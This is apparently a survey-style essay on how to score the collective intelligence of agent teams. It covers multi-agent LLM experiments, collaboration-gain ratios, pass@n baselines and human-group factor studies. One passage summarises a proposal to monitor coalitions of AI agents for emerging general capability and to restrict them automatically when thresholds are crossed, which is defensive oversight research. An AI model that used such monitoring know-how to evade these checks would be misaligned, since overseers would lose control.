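The test is a game on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Two objects called Good and Evil move around it, each repeating a fixed pattern. An agent earns 1 point for sharing a square with Good and half a point for being next to it, and loses the same amounts for sharing a square with Evil or being next to it. The agent sees only its own square and the eight around it, so it usually has to search.

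Chmait and colleagues could separately vary how hard the movement pattern was to predict and how hard the grid was to search. Irregular patterns are harder to predict, so the researchers used a compression method to estimate each pattern's complexity, as a stand-in for K. Search gets harder as the grid grows, which they measured by the number of bits needed to specify both objects' positions. A 10-by-10 grid allows 100 × 99 arrangements, so specifying one takes just over 13.2 bits, compared with about 19.6 for a 30-by-30 grid.

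For each run, they calculated

*score = total reward of all agents over all steps / (number of agents × number of steps)*

and then took the plain average over all the environments with the same size of grid. The formula gives every sampled environment equal weight, so it drops Legg and Hutter's preference for simple ones. Chmait and colleagues don't assume that the test measures general intelligence, and use the word "intelligence" to mean effectiveness on this test. In effect, they treat their score as formative.

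Most of their groups consisted of simple searching agents, which move to the best square they can see. These agents could cooperate in four ways. They could leave false rewards on the grid as hints to one another, or hold an auction at every step so that the agent that saw the highest reward led the rest. They could also follow an "oracle", an extra agent that knows where Good will go next, or pool everything they saw. Groups of ten agents got these scores over 1,000 runs of 50 steps:

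| Cooperation | 13.2 bits (small grid) | 17.2 bits | 19.6 bits (large grid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Leaving hints | 0.403 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Auctioning leadership | 0.374 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Following an oracle | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| Pooling observations | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.211 |

The scores are very reliable, varying by less than 0.001 when the researchers repeated an experiment. Every kind of cooperation beat working alone, but the best kind depended on the grid. Following an oracle worked best by far on the small grid. On the large grid, pooling did nearly three times as well as following the oracle, probably because agents rarely came close enough to the oracle to see it.

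Anyone who wants one number for each group must therefore decide how much weight to give each grid size. If the index included only the smallest and largest grids, following an oracle would score higher than pooling whenever the smallest grid had more than about 42% of the weight. Chmait and colleagues tested five sizes, and with equal weights on all five, pooling would score 0.30 and following an oracle 0.24. An engineer who expects agents to search large, unfamiliar spaces has a good reason to give the large grids more weight, but without such a purpose there is no reason to prefer either ranking.

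They also varied several other factors:

- **Group size.** They tested groups of 5 to 70 agents. Scores generally rose with size, but the first few extra agents helped most. With five agents, following an oracle beat auctions; with ten or more, auctions won.
- **Time.** On the 17.2-bit grid, auctions did better than following an oracle for about the first 300 steps, after which the oracle's followers overtook them. Chmait and colleagues also report that searching groups beat groups of one kind of learning agent at 50 steps and lost to them at 300. Their own main table casts doubt on the first half of this claim, since the learning group's score on the small grid at 50 steps was already 0.451.
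- **Task complexity.** All agents did worse when the objects moved in more complex patterns. When the agents started next to Good and hardly needed to search, searching agents did no better together than alone, so their earlier advantage came from helping one another find it. Learning agents still benefited from working together.
- **Communication.** Chmait (2017), in *Understanding and Measuring Collective Intelligence Across Different Cognitive Systems*, summarises an earlier experiment in which communication could make up for poor observation. Some groups whose members could perceive little improved significantly when they communicated more.
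- **Organisation.** Groups in which every agent shared its observations with every other did best, but 70 agents need 2,415 links to do this. Groups in which one agent controlled all the others did about as well as agents working alone.

The per-agent average suits some groups better than others. In a hierarchy, agents passed information upwards, and the one at the top scored far above the group's average. If a team only has to submit one answer, only the submitting agent's success may matter, and averaging in the others would then underrate the team.

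### Adjusting for complexity and overlap

In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) criticise benchmarks that weight their tests equally or subjectively, because developers can raise their scores by concentrating on a few key tests. To choose weights, they propose measuring two properties of the tasks.

The first is complexity, measured by training neural networks of many sizes on a task and finding the smallest that reaches each level of performance. A task that needs larger networks counts as more complex.

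The second is dissimilarity. They train networks on mixtures of two tasks, going in steps from all of one to all of the other. If the results lie on a straight line between those for the two pure tasks, the tasks have a lot in common. The area between that line and the actual curve measures how different the tasks are. Recognising handwritten digits and recognising objects in small photographs came out as quite similar, with a dissimilarity of 0.018. The digit task compared with itself gave 0.0002, close to the ideal of 0.

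Pereyda and Holder treat each task as a point in space. Its distance from the origin is its complexity, and its direction depends on how dissimilar it is to the other tasks. A system's performance on the task, scored from 0 to 1, moves the point towards the origin. The system's AIQ is the volume enclosed by the points and the origin.

For example, two unrelated tasks might have complexities of 4 and 2. The lines from the origin to their points form a right angle, so the "volume" is the area of a triangle. A perfect system gets ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. A system that scores 0.5 on the first task and 1 on the second gets ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. Adding a copy of either task would put a second point in the same place and leave the area unchanged.

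Zhou and colleagues treat overlap the opposite way, since the ACI score gives more weight to tasks that correlate strongly with the others. Someone building an index who includes three nearly identical tasks may just be counting the same skill three times.

A volume also penalizes low results heavily. In the example, a system with a perfect score on the first task and zero on the second would have an AIQ of 0, even though its average performance was 0.5. In four dimensions, a system that achieved half the maximum on everything would enclose only a sixteenth of the full volume. On 16 versions of a pole-balancing task, Pereyda and Holder's simplest networks had an AIQ near 0 but a much higher average performance. They infer that these networks did well only on versions that were easy or alike, but the geometry may explain part of the difference.

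The framework makes it harder to inflate a score with duplicate tests, but it still requires judgement. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that dissimilarity depends on the networks used to measure it, so the pool of networks plays a role similar to that of the reference machine. They also tested only single systems. For a team, two tasks might involve the same reasoning but require very different coordination, for example if every agent has all the facts in one task and only some of them in the other. Measuring dissimilarity with networks that work alone wouldn't reveal that difference.

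Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, while Pereyda and Holder give more credit for complex ones. Both have principled reasons, so appealing to principle doesn't settle how much a hard task should count.

### Choosing weights for a decision

How an index will be used can often settle choices about its definition that mathematics can't. Someone choosing between designs for a team only needs to rank them. The tasks should resemble the work the team will do, weighted by how often each kind of work comes up and how much it matters, and every design should have the same budget.

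Tracking progress over time requires a fixed scale. ACI is poorly suited to this because a group's score depends on which other groups are in the sample. A weighted sum of results on fixed tasks doesn't have this problem, but it will stop rising once systems get nearly everything right. Its makers will then have to add harder tasks and run the old and new sets side by side for a while to link the scores.

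A regulator or platform operator might instead want a threshold that triggers closer oversight. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills. Testing each agent separately could miss it, so a threshold might be needed for the group.

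They do ask for measurements of a group's capability. They suggest looking for networks of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence. This would mean tracking how complex a task the most capable coalitions can handle, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable, tightly connected clusters of agents are forming. Since the change might be gradual, they recommend watching trends as well as thresholds. They also want agents to be restricted automatically when certain measures cross a limit, for example when success on benchmark tasks suddenly jumps.

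Tomašev and colleagues list these as separate signals and don't combine them into an index. The purpose is to notice dangerous abilities early, so an index that combined them would need different weights from one for a buyer comparing teams. An equally weighted index of ten tasks would rise by only 10 points if a coalition went from never succeeding at one of them to always succeeding. An overseer who acted only after a 15-point rise would not respond, even if that task was breaking into computer networks.

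## The view that the number should measure what interaction adds

An agent system can perform well because its members are capable, it uses a lot of computation, or its agents work well together. The ACI score and the indices without a general factor reflect all three. Some researchers think the number should measure only the gain from interaction.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate the effect of interaction from the effect of having more agents. Agents had 12 hours to improve a program that classifies the points of a network, and an automatic scorer rated each attempt. One agent working alone averaged 52.1 points out of 100, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. When ten agents worked without communicating and the scorer picked the best of their results, that result averaged 69.1. So 17.0 of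 the team's 26.9-point advantage came from having ten agents' attempts to choose from, which leaves 9.9 for interaction.

### Dividing by the best single agent

Fan and colleagues define the collaboration gain as

*Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S*

where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. If the group gets 66% of problems right and the single agent gets 60%, Γ is 1.1. The dividing line is 1 because that is the value to expect if interaction has no effect. Below 1, the agents may be repeating one another's work, or spending more on coordination than it is worth.

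The word "best" makes this baseline demanding, because Fan and colleagues want the single agent to use the most effective strategy available to it. That might mean answering a question many times and keeping the most common answer.

They propose Γ mainly as a tool for designers. Someone who changes a group, for instance by rewiring its network, would first check whether performance improves and then whether Γ is reliably above 1. Only a change that passes both checks counts as contributing to collaboration.

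This procedure can approve a change that reduces what interaction adds. Suppose a team scores 0.60 and a single agent on the same budget scores 0.50, so Γ is 1.2. The designer then doubles the number of agents. The team now scores 0.66, but a single agent with the doubled budget scores 0.60, so Γ falls to 1.1. The change passes because the team's performance has improved and Γ is still above 1. Comparing Γ before and after the change would reveal the drop.

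Fan and colleagues expect critics to say that all this is too much work and that absolute accuracy is easier to track. They reply that accuracy alone can't show whether an improvement came from better organisation or more resources. That seems right, but it means that every test of a group requires a second, carefully tuned test of a single agent.

### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues use independent agents as their baseline, as studies of human groups have often done with people, and express the group's budget as a number of agents:

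*n_B = tokens the group generates / average tokens one independent agent generates*

Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write. If a group generates 60,000 tokens and an agent working alone generates 10,000, the group has a budget of six agents. The comparison then uses six independent agents that run the same model, each with the information that one member of the group had. The group can reach three levels:

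- **Level 1:** it is more accurate than one independent agent.
- **Level 2:** it is more accurate than the majority vote of n_B independent agents.
- **Level 3:** its accuracy exceeds pass@n_B, the probability that at least one of the n_B independent agents is right.

The group has to pass a statistical test at each level before it can try for the next. If *p* is the probability that an independent agent answers a particular question correctly,

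*pass@n = 1 − mean over all questions of (1 − p)^n*

For example, if *p* is 0.3 for every question and there are four agents, the probability that they are all wrong is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. Pass@4 is therefore 0.76. A fifth agent would raise it to 0.83, and each further agent would add less.

Pass@4 has to be calculated for each question before averaging across questions. If agents answer half the questions correctly 60% of the time and never answer the other half correctly, their average accuracy is 0.3, but pass@4 is only 0.49 because extra attempts don't help with questions that no agent can answer.

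No rule that selects among independent answers, whether a majority vote or a judge that reads all the agents' reasoning, can exceed pass@n. In the example, all four answers are wrong 24% of the time, so even a perfect judge would be right only 76% of the time. A group that does better must have produced right answers that its members would not have found separately, so reaching level 3 is strong evidence that interaction helped.

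A majority vote can be much easier to beat. If there are only two possible answers and each of three agents is independently right with probability 0.3, their majority is right only 22% of the time, so voting is worse than asking one agent.

One detail favours the groups. The budget counts the tokens that agents generate, so it leaves out the cost of reading one another's messages.

### Shared and split information

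Interaction added little when every agent could read the whole question. An agent that already has all the evidence learns little from a message that repeats it. He and colleagues tested three existing methods with Qwen3.5-9B agents: debate, a shared message board, and a coordinator that delegates parts of the task. None beat the majority vote on any of six benchmarks. With the larger Qwen3.8-27B model, groups using a message board or debate didn't clearly beat even a single agent on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

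Results were very different on DocSweep, where all the agents can open the same documents but no agent can read them all. Groups that organised themselves got 20.0% right, partly because their members opened overlapping documents. When the designers assigned three agents to read separate parts and a fourth to combine their findings, accuracy rose to 93.0%, 75.9 points above pass@n.

On HiddenBench, with its split facts, the result depended heavily on what the agents told one another:

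| What four agents exchanged | Accuracy | Budget in agents | Pass@n | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% | −33.1 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% | −1.5 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds with a hint | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% | +10.9 |
| A record with everyone's facts attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% | +19.0 |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% | +31.0 |

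Agents that exchanged conclusions tended to adopt one another's mistakes, because each had reached its conclusion from partial facts. Forwarding only the facts worked better. Its margin over pass@n was 12.0 points larger than the shared record's. Higher accuracy accounted for 7.8 of those points, and the other 4.2 came from its smaller budget, which lowered the pass@n baseline.

The margin of 31.0 points also depends on what the independent agents knew. He and colleagues ran another baseline, in which one agent had the same budget and all the facts. It got 94.2% right, 1.7 points less than the group. The larger margin is the right one if the facts have to stay separate, for example because they belong to different companies, and the smaller one is right if a single agent could be given all of them.

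He and colleagues also have evidence that skill at interacting can be separate from individual ability. They trained 9-billion-parameter agents on messages that the agents' own group had produced. After the first round of training, the agents were no more accurate alone than before, but the group had gained 17.7 points. Testing the members individually would not have revealed this improvement, which is a good argument for measuring gain.

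### Looking for synergy inside the group

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* looks for signs in the agents' behaviour that the group is more than a collection of individuals, rather than comparing the group with a single agent. Its author, Christoph Riedl, also led the pooled study of 1,356 human groups.

His tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information is synergistic if several things provide it only together. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, seeing one coin gives no information about whether the two match, but seeing both shows whether they do.

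In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each choose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 105 and everyone chooses 10. The total of 100 is too low, so they all go up to 11, and the total of 110 is too high. They will go back and forth forever unless some of them react differently from the rest.

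The main test calculates

*S = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(agent's number now; V next)*

where I is mutual information and V is the group's error, the total minus the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual numbers do, even after adding up what each of them predicts. The test can miss real synergy, though. If several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times. A second test therefore takes two agents at a time and isolates the information about their next moves that only the pair provides. Riedl compares the results with shuffled versions of the data to rule out patterns that would appear without coordination.

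He ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. Some groups received only the rules. In others, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the rest, agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do. Both tests found synergy in all three conditions, but only the groups told to think about other agents showed stable coordination towards the target.

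Even so, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents have in common) predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl notes that he used only one task and says future work should connect measures of synergy with performance more directly. He doesn't claim that groups do better than one agent. In this game they probably wouldn't, since an agent that controlled the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

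The evidence for any particular group is also weak. On the main test, about 3.5% of the experiments individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding comes from combining hundreds of groups, so the test isn't yet suitable for scoring a single system.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures collaboration by the share of a team's actions that helped complete the task. Its 100 tasks take place in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills might have to mine ore, smelt it and forge a sword. A language model starts from the actions that completed the task and works backwards, marking every earlier action that made a later one possible. A human judge agreed with it on 82% of a sample of 84 decisions. Causal collaboration effectiveness is the number of marked actions divided by all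 actions, or 0 if the team fails. In one run, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44. The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.320. But the measure mixes success with efficiency. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.294 because it failed more often, yet it wasted fewer actions than Gemini when it succeeded. The measure also subtracts no baseline, so a lone agent that completed a task without wasting an action would get the maximum score of 1.

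### Evidence for and against a gain

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains come from extra computation. Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality from information theory, which implies that a message an agent writes after reading some material can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. A single agent with all the material could write the same message and then do whatever its recipient would have done, so it should be able to do at least as well as the team.

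This holds only if the single agent has all the material and uses it perfectly. The inequality also doesn't account for the computation that reasoning takes, so it can't be used to determine what happens when computation is limited. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but an agent that has already found them can still save another agent a lot of work by sharing them.

The experiments are more persuasive. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts to be linked together. They used four models and gave both sides the same cap on "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Debate was the most consistently strong kind of team. These are average accuracies across the models and question sets, with Γ calculated against the better of the two single agents:

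| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Single agent told to analyse first | Debate | Γ for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.337 | 0.370 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.380 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.397 | 0.388 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.99 |

Teams had an advantage only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens or more, a single agent was best or statistically tied for best. The choice of baseline also matters, since debate's Γ in the first row would be 1.28 instead of 1.10 if it were measured against the ordinary single agent.

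Teams did better against the single agent when Tran and Kiela corrupted the text. With 70% of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps overtook the single agent. The experiments didn't involve tools, and the token caps were maximums that a system didn't have to reach.

Other controlled comparisons have produced mixed results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that debate beat a vote among independent answers by 1.3 points at equal computation, and that a method in which models combine one another's drafts beat the vote by 2.7 points. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same prompts on creative-thinking tasks, and the single agents produced more varied ideas.

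*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) provides the most striking evidence for a gain. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. Agents in a team shared a log of their findings and failures. Park and colleagues call the team's success rate team@k and the success rate of the best of *k* independent agents best@k.

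Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching a team of three took 13 independent agents, roughly four times as many, and matching a team of five took 33, roughly seven times as many.

Counting agents somewhat overstates the teams' advantage, because team members generated nearly twice as many tokens as independent agents did. The gain is still large, since independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five to match it. By He and colleagues' method, the team's budget would equal that of about ten independent agents. Even the best of 13 independent agents solved only 4.7% of games, so the team would clearly beat pass@n.

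The gain was concentrated in a few games, and teams of five solved only four of the 25 at least once. In one of these, none of 64 independent attempts succeeded, but the team won 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves never won that game, so the team's larger total budget doesn't explain its success. But when five agents shared one agent's moves, they did worse than the single agent. Communication uses part of the budget at the start, and agents need enough left to benefit from it.

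Park and colleagues think teams do well when agents can check whether a discovery is real. In these games, clearing a level shows that an idea works, so other agents can safely build on it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where partial progress is harder to judge, teams of two did better than a single attempt but no better than the better of two attempts.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since every task they used had an automatic scorer. A team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of twelve tasks, but a single team of 100 did worse than ten separate teams of ten on every task where they tried it.

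Here are some of the main results side by side. The baselines differ, so the ratios are not directly comparable:

| Study | Task | Group | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Linked-fact questions, debate, 1,000 tokens | 0.388 | 0.418 (one agent) | 0.93 |
| He and colleagues | Science questions, message board | 0.909 | 0.948 (pass@n) | 0.96 |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifying network points, team of ten | 79.0 | 69.1 (best of ten) | 1.14 |
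| He and colleagues | Split facts, fact forwarding | 0.959 | 0.649 (pass@n) | 1.48 |
| Park and colleagues | ARC-AGI-3, team of five | 8.0% | 2.2% (best of five) | 3.6 |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Groups do well when each agent has something the others lack, such as a private fact or a discovery that others can verify. They do badly when all the agents have the same text and none can tell a good argument from a bad one.

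### What a measure of gain leaves out

A weak system can have a higher ratio than a strong one. A group that scores 0.30 when a single agent scores 0.20 has a Γ of 1.5, while a group that scores 0.72 when a single agent scores 0.80 has a Γ of 0.9.

Real results have the same problem. The team with a ratio of 3.6 failed 92% of its games, and Park and colleagues say that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. A group of those models would have almost no room for gain. The equal-budget ladder can also mislead. The message-board group that got 36.9% right on HiddenBench reached level 2, because its members would have voted for the wrong answer even more often. A message-board group with the same model got 90.9% right on GPQA-Diamond but didn't reach level 1.

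A ratio is also undefined where interaction matters most. In the game that no independent agent solved, calculating it would mean dividing the team's 65% by zero. Subtracting the baseline instead avoids this but can change the ranking. A group that improves from 0.20 to 0.30 has a higher ratio than one that improves from 0.75 to 0.90, but a smaller difference. Fan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they chose the ratio for its simplicity and that other functions of the two scores are possible.

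They also say that Γ depends on the task. For each task, researchers have to decide what counts as performance, whether to measure the budget in tokens, samples or tool uses, and which single-agent strategy is best. A Γ of 1.2 may therefore mean different things in programming and in medical diagnosis. To get one number for a system across many tasks, someone would still have to choose the tasks and their weights, as with any other index.

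The single agent's strategy causes the most trouble, because nobody can be sure they have found the best one. A researcher who misses a better strategy will overstate the gain, and a developer who wants a high Γ has little reason to look for one.

Even a perfectly measured gain does not indicate absolute capability. A group with a Γ of 0.9 could be the most capable system available, and a regulator worried about what it can do would need to know that. Fan and colleagues offer Γ as a signal for designers, who may not need this information. A buyer would learn more from the two scores behind the ratio. From a group score of 0.72 and a single-agent score of 0.80, the buyer can see that the group is fairly good and that a single agent would do better with the same computation.

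## The view that several scores are needed

A profile is a set of separate scores reported side by side. A buyer who asks for the group's score and the single agent's score, as well as the ratio between them, is already asking for one. Some researchers think a group's performance alone needs a profile. They argue that collective ability has several parts, so a group can be strong in one and weak in another, and that the best way to organise a group for one kind of work is often wrong for another.

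Much of this research sorts tasks by a scheme that the psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984. The scheme divides group work into four kinds, with two types of task in each. Groups *generate* when they make plans or come up with ideas. They *choose* when they solve problems that have a right answer or decide issues that don't. They *negotiate* when they settle differences of opinion or conflicts of interest, and they *execute* when they compete against opponents or work to a set standard.

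### How many dimensions human groups have

If groups have a general ability, those that do well on one of McGrath's task types should tend to do well on the others. *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* (Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, 2019) pooled results from 13 studies of 745 teams, including both of Woolley's original experiments. The studies covered five of the eight types. The ten correlations between these five types ranged from −0.17 to +0.17 and averaged about 0.01. The first factor accounted for 17% of the variance and the second for 15%, compared with 43% and 18% in Woolley's first experiment. A single-factor model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.73, below the 0.90 threshold for a good fit.

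Graf and colleagues concluded that there were three factors, which they called creativity, conflict resolution and execution. But each factor almost entirely reflects one type of task. Generating ideas had a loading of 0.89 on the first, resolving conflicts 0.99 on the second and executing tasks 0.90 on the third, while all other loadings were between -0.22 and 0.22. The two types of choosing task hardly loaded on any factor. These results look more like five types of task with very little in common than three abilities, which is an even bigger problem for a general score. The figures were initial results from a review still in progress.

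Valerie Graf-Drasch and her co-authors published a fuller comparison of 21 studies in 2022 and reached a more qualified conclusion. In *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023) explain that how well a group's performance on one task predicts its performance on another depends on the structure of the tasks. A task is well-structured if people can verify the right answer and have a dependable procedure for reaching it. Groups that do well on one well-structured task tend to do well on others, but a group's result on one ill-structured task does little to predict its result on the next.

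Gimpel's team adds a second distinction, between tasks that consist mostly of individual work and tasks that need a lot of coordination:

| | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual work | Copying a text | Brainstorming |
| Mostly coordination | Estimating a number | Judging a moral dilemma |

As far as Gimpel and colleagues know, every study that found a general factor used a battery with a large share of tasks like copying a text, where the group's result is roughly the sum of what its members do separately. A group of fast typists would do well on such a task without much teamwork.

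Woolley's own data fit this pattern. The strongest correlation in her first experiment was between visual puzzles and typing, and the weakest was between brainstorming and moral judgment. Zhou and colleagues scored all five of their tasks automatically, even writing. They therefore found the ACI factor in the kind of tasks where research on people would lead us to expect a general factor, and their results don't establish whether it extends to work without checkable answers.

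The setting might matter as well. *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no collective intelligence factor in groups that worked together by computer, but Woolley's collaborators found one in their online groups.

*High-performing teams* reports an independent test with 85 university students in 29 groups. They took two vocabulary tests, solved visual puzzles, brainstormed and answered questions about a short film. The average correlation between the five results was 0.26, close to Woolley's 0.28, but a two-factor model fitted better than a one-factor model (CFI 0.83 against 0.69). One factor covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory of the film, the other covered the vocabulary tests, and the two correlated at only 0.25. The researchers liken them to fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge).

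This is weak evidence for two abilities. Even the better model fitted poorly, another check on the same data suggested three factors, and 29 groups is a very small sample for choosing between models. Two vocabulary tests also tend to correlate because they both test vocabulary, so the second factor may reflect the choice of tests more than any property of the groups.

Riedl and Woolley both defend a general factor, and both also worked on *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, which finds strong support for three factors beneath it: memory, attention and reasoning. The three factors come from a theory, described in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, of how groups solve many kinds of problem over time as conditions change. Roughly, memory is a group's ability to use what different members know, attention is its ability to stay focused on what matters, and reasoning is its ability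 to make decisions together.

The three-factor model explained the data better than the alternatives, especially for groups that had been together long enough to develop these shared processes. Groups of AI agents may differ in the same way. A team that keeps shared notes for months can learn which member to trust on chemistry, which a group that starts afresh on every question can't do. Such a team might therefore need a separate score for memory even if a group without shared notes doesn't.

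The studies don't agree on what a profile should contain. Creativity, conflict resolution and execution are kinds of work. Memory, attention and reasoning are processes that a group might use in all three. Fluid and crystallised intelligence come from research on individuals.

### When groups beat their own members

Whether a group does better than its own members depends on the task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, asked people to assign students to rooms. Some rooms suited a student better than others, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students out of adjacent rooms. The researchers made some versions of the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules, and left everything else the same. On complex versions, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more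 efficient than the most efficient one.

The University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform…*, adds that the groups' solutions got worse as the task became more complex, but that their growing speed outweighed the loss of quality. How well a group does on this task therefore depends on whether the score counts speed, quality or a combination.

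*The Task Space* extends the comparison to 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The researchers had 1,231 people work alone or in groups of three or six, and compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. Groups beat a random individual from this set on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best individual on only five. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better, depending on the task, its complexity and the size of the group.

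Teams of language models show a similar gap. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams consistently matched or beat their average member on three exercises from research on human groups, including one about surviving on the moon, but they didn't match their best member. Whether these teams seem worth using would therefore depend on whether they were scored against their average member or their best one.

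*The Task Space* also gives a reason not to build a profile from McGrath's types. Groups beat the best individual at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, although both are generating tasks. When the researchers used McGrath's types to predict how much groups would gain on five new tasks, they did no better than with predictions that ignored the task. They then tried 24 features of each task, such as whether it has one best solution and whether members can usefully divide it up. This lowered the typical error in predicting whether groups would beat the best individual from 0.37 to 0.28. The most useful information was whether a task has an answer that people can show to be correct, which fits what Graf-Drasch and her co-authors found about structure.

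But groups can gain more on some tasks than on others without changing rank. For example, all groups could gain more from constructing words than from writing advertisements, while the same groups came top at both. The case against a single score would be stronger if one group beat another at one kind of work but lost to it at a different kind.

### Networks that suit different tasks

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* provides this kind of evidence for artificial agents, although its agents are search algorithms, not language models. Each group of 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents divides 32 numbers equally among its members, and a mathematical function scores all 32 together. At every step, each agent looks at its own numbers and those of the agents it is connected to, then changes its own to get the best result it can from what it sees.

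In this model, two agents are connected if they can interpret each other's actions. Agents with many connections are "generalists" and agents with few are "specialists". The researchers compared 18 types of network on 30 tasks, running each combination of conditions 250 times. They measured how hard each task was in four respects: generating new solutions, choosing between options, coordinating decisions that depend on one another, and negotiating between competing goals. These four match McGrath's kinds of work, except that coordination replaces execution.

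The results for three properties of the networks are below. Density is the share of possible connections that a network actually has. Path length is the average number of steps it takes to get from one agent to another, so it tends to be longer in sparse networks. The figures are in standard deviations of performance:

| Network property | All tasks | Generate | Choose | Coordinate | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
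| Density | +0.07 | +0.87 | +0.97 | +1.60 | −0.55 |
| Decentralisation | −0.13 | +0.77 | +1.10 | +1.84 | −0.68 |
| Path length | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.94 | +0.24 |

Across all the properties the researchers measured, the average absolute effect was 0.07 standard deviations for tasks in general and 0.33 for particular kinds of task.

A dense network seems to help with coordination because agents can see what others are doing and adjust. The researchers suggest that it harms negotiation because well-connected agents settle on a poor compromise before exploring better ones. Negotiation went best in sparse networks where a few generalists mediated between specialists.

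Averaging can hide effects like these. Suppose half of a company's work is coordination and half is negotiation. The average effect of density is then (1.60 − 0.55) / 2, or about +0.53, which understates the benefit for coordination and hides the harm to negotiation. If coordination is 29% of the work and negotiation is 71%, the average is 0.29 × 1.60 − 0.71 × 0.55, or about +0.07. Someone who saw only that average would think density hardly mattered, even though it has a large effect on both kinds of task. At about 26% coordination, the two effects cancel out.

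The study's +0.07 for all tasks comes from a separate statistical model; the plain average of the four density figures would be +0.72. The figure for each kind of task also includes how high or low scores on that kind of task tend to be regardless of density, so +1.60 is not the effect of density alone. The direction of the effects is more secure than their size, since path length shows the opposite pattern to density, as it should. One exception is the fully connected network, which did worse on coordination and better on negotiation than expected from its density.

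The best network also depended on how far agents could search in one step. In groups of eight that could change each number by up to 10% of its range, unconnected agents scored 0.956 and fully connected agents 0.896. With a limit of 0.1%, fully connected agents did better, scoring 0.674 compared with 0.628. The researchers explain that each connection gives an agent more information about which direction to go in, but also more numbers to take into account. The information is more useful when steps are tiny, while the extra numbers make the search harder when agents have a large range to explore. With a limit of 1%, specialists found better solutions than generalists (0.937 compared with 0.873) but took 76 steps instead of 59, so a single score would also have to weigh solution quality against time.

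Because these agents don't write messages, they can't persuade or mislead one another as language models can. The effects of search distance held for two other search algorithms, but they were weaker or reversed for agents that made random changes. A team of language models could behave differently again, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to choosing its network.

The pattern suggests how research on agents could find both a general factor and task-specific designs. Dense, decentralised networks did better at generating, choosing and coordinating, and worse only at negotiating. A battery without a negotiation task, such as Zhou's, would rank these networks fairly consistently, and researchers could easily attribute that consistency to a general ability.

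### A general score above the subscores

Defenders of a general factor can accept much of this. Research on individual intelligence has long combined a general factor with narrower ones. Graf and colleagues describe John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 450 data sets, which puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, with abilities such as memory, learning and visual perception below it. A test can likewise report both an overall score and several subscores.

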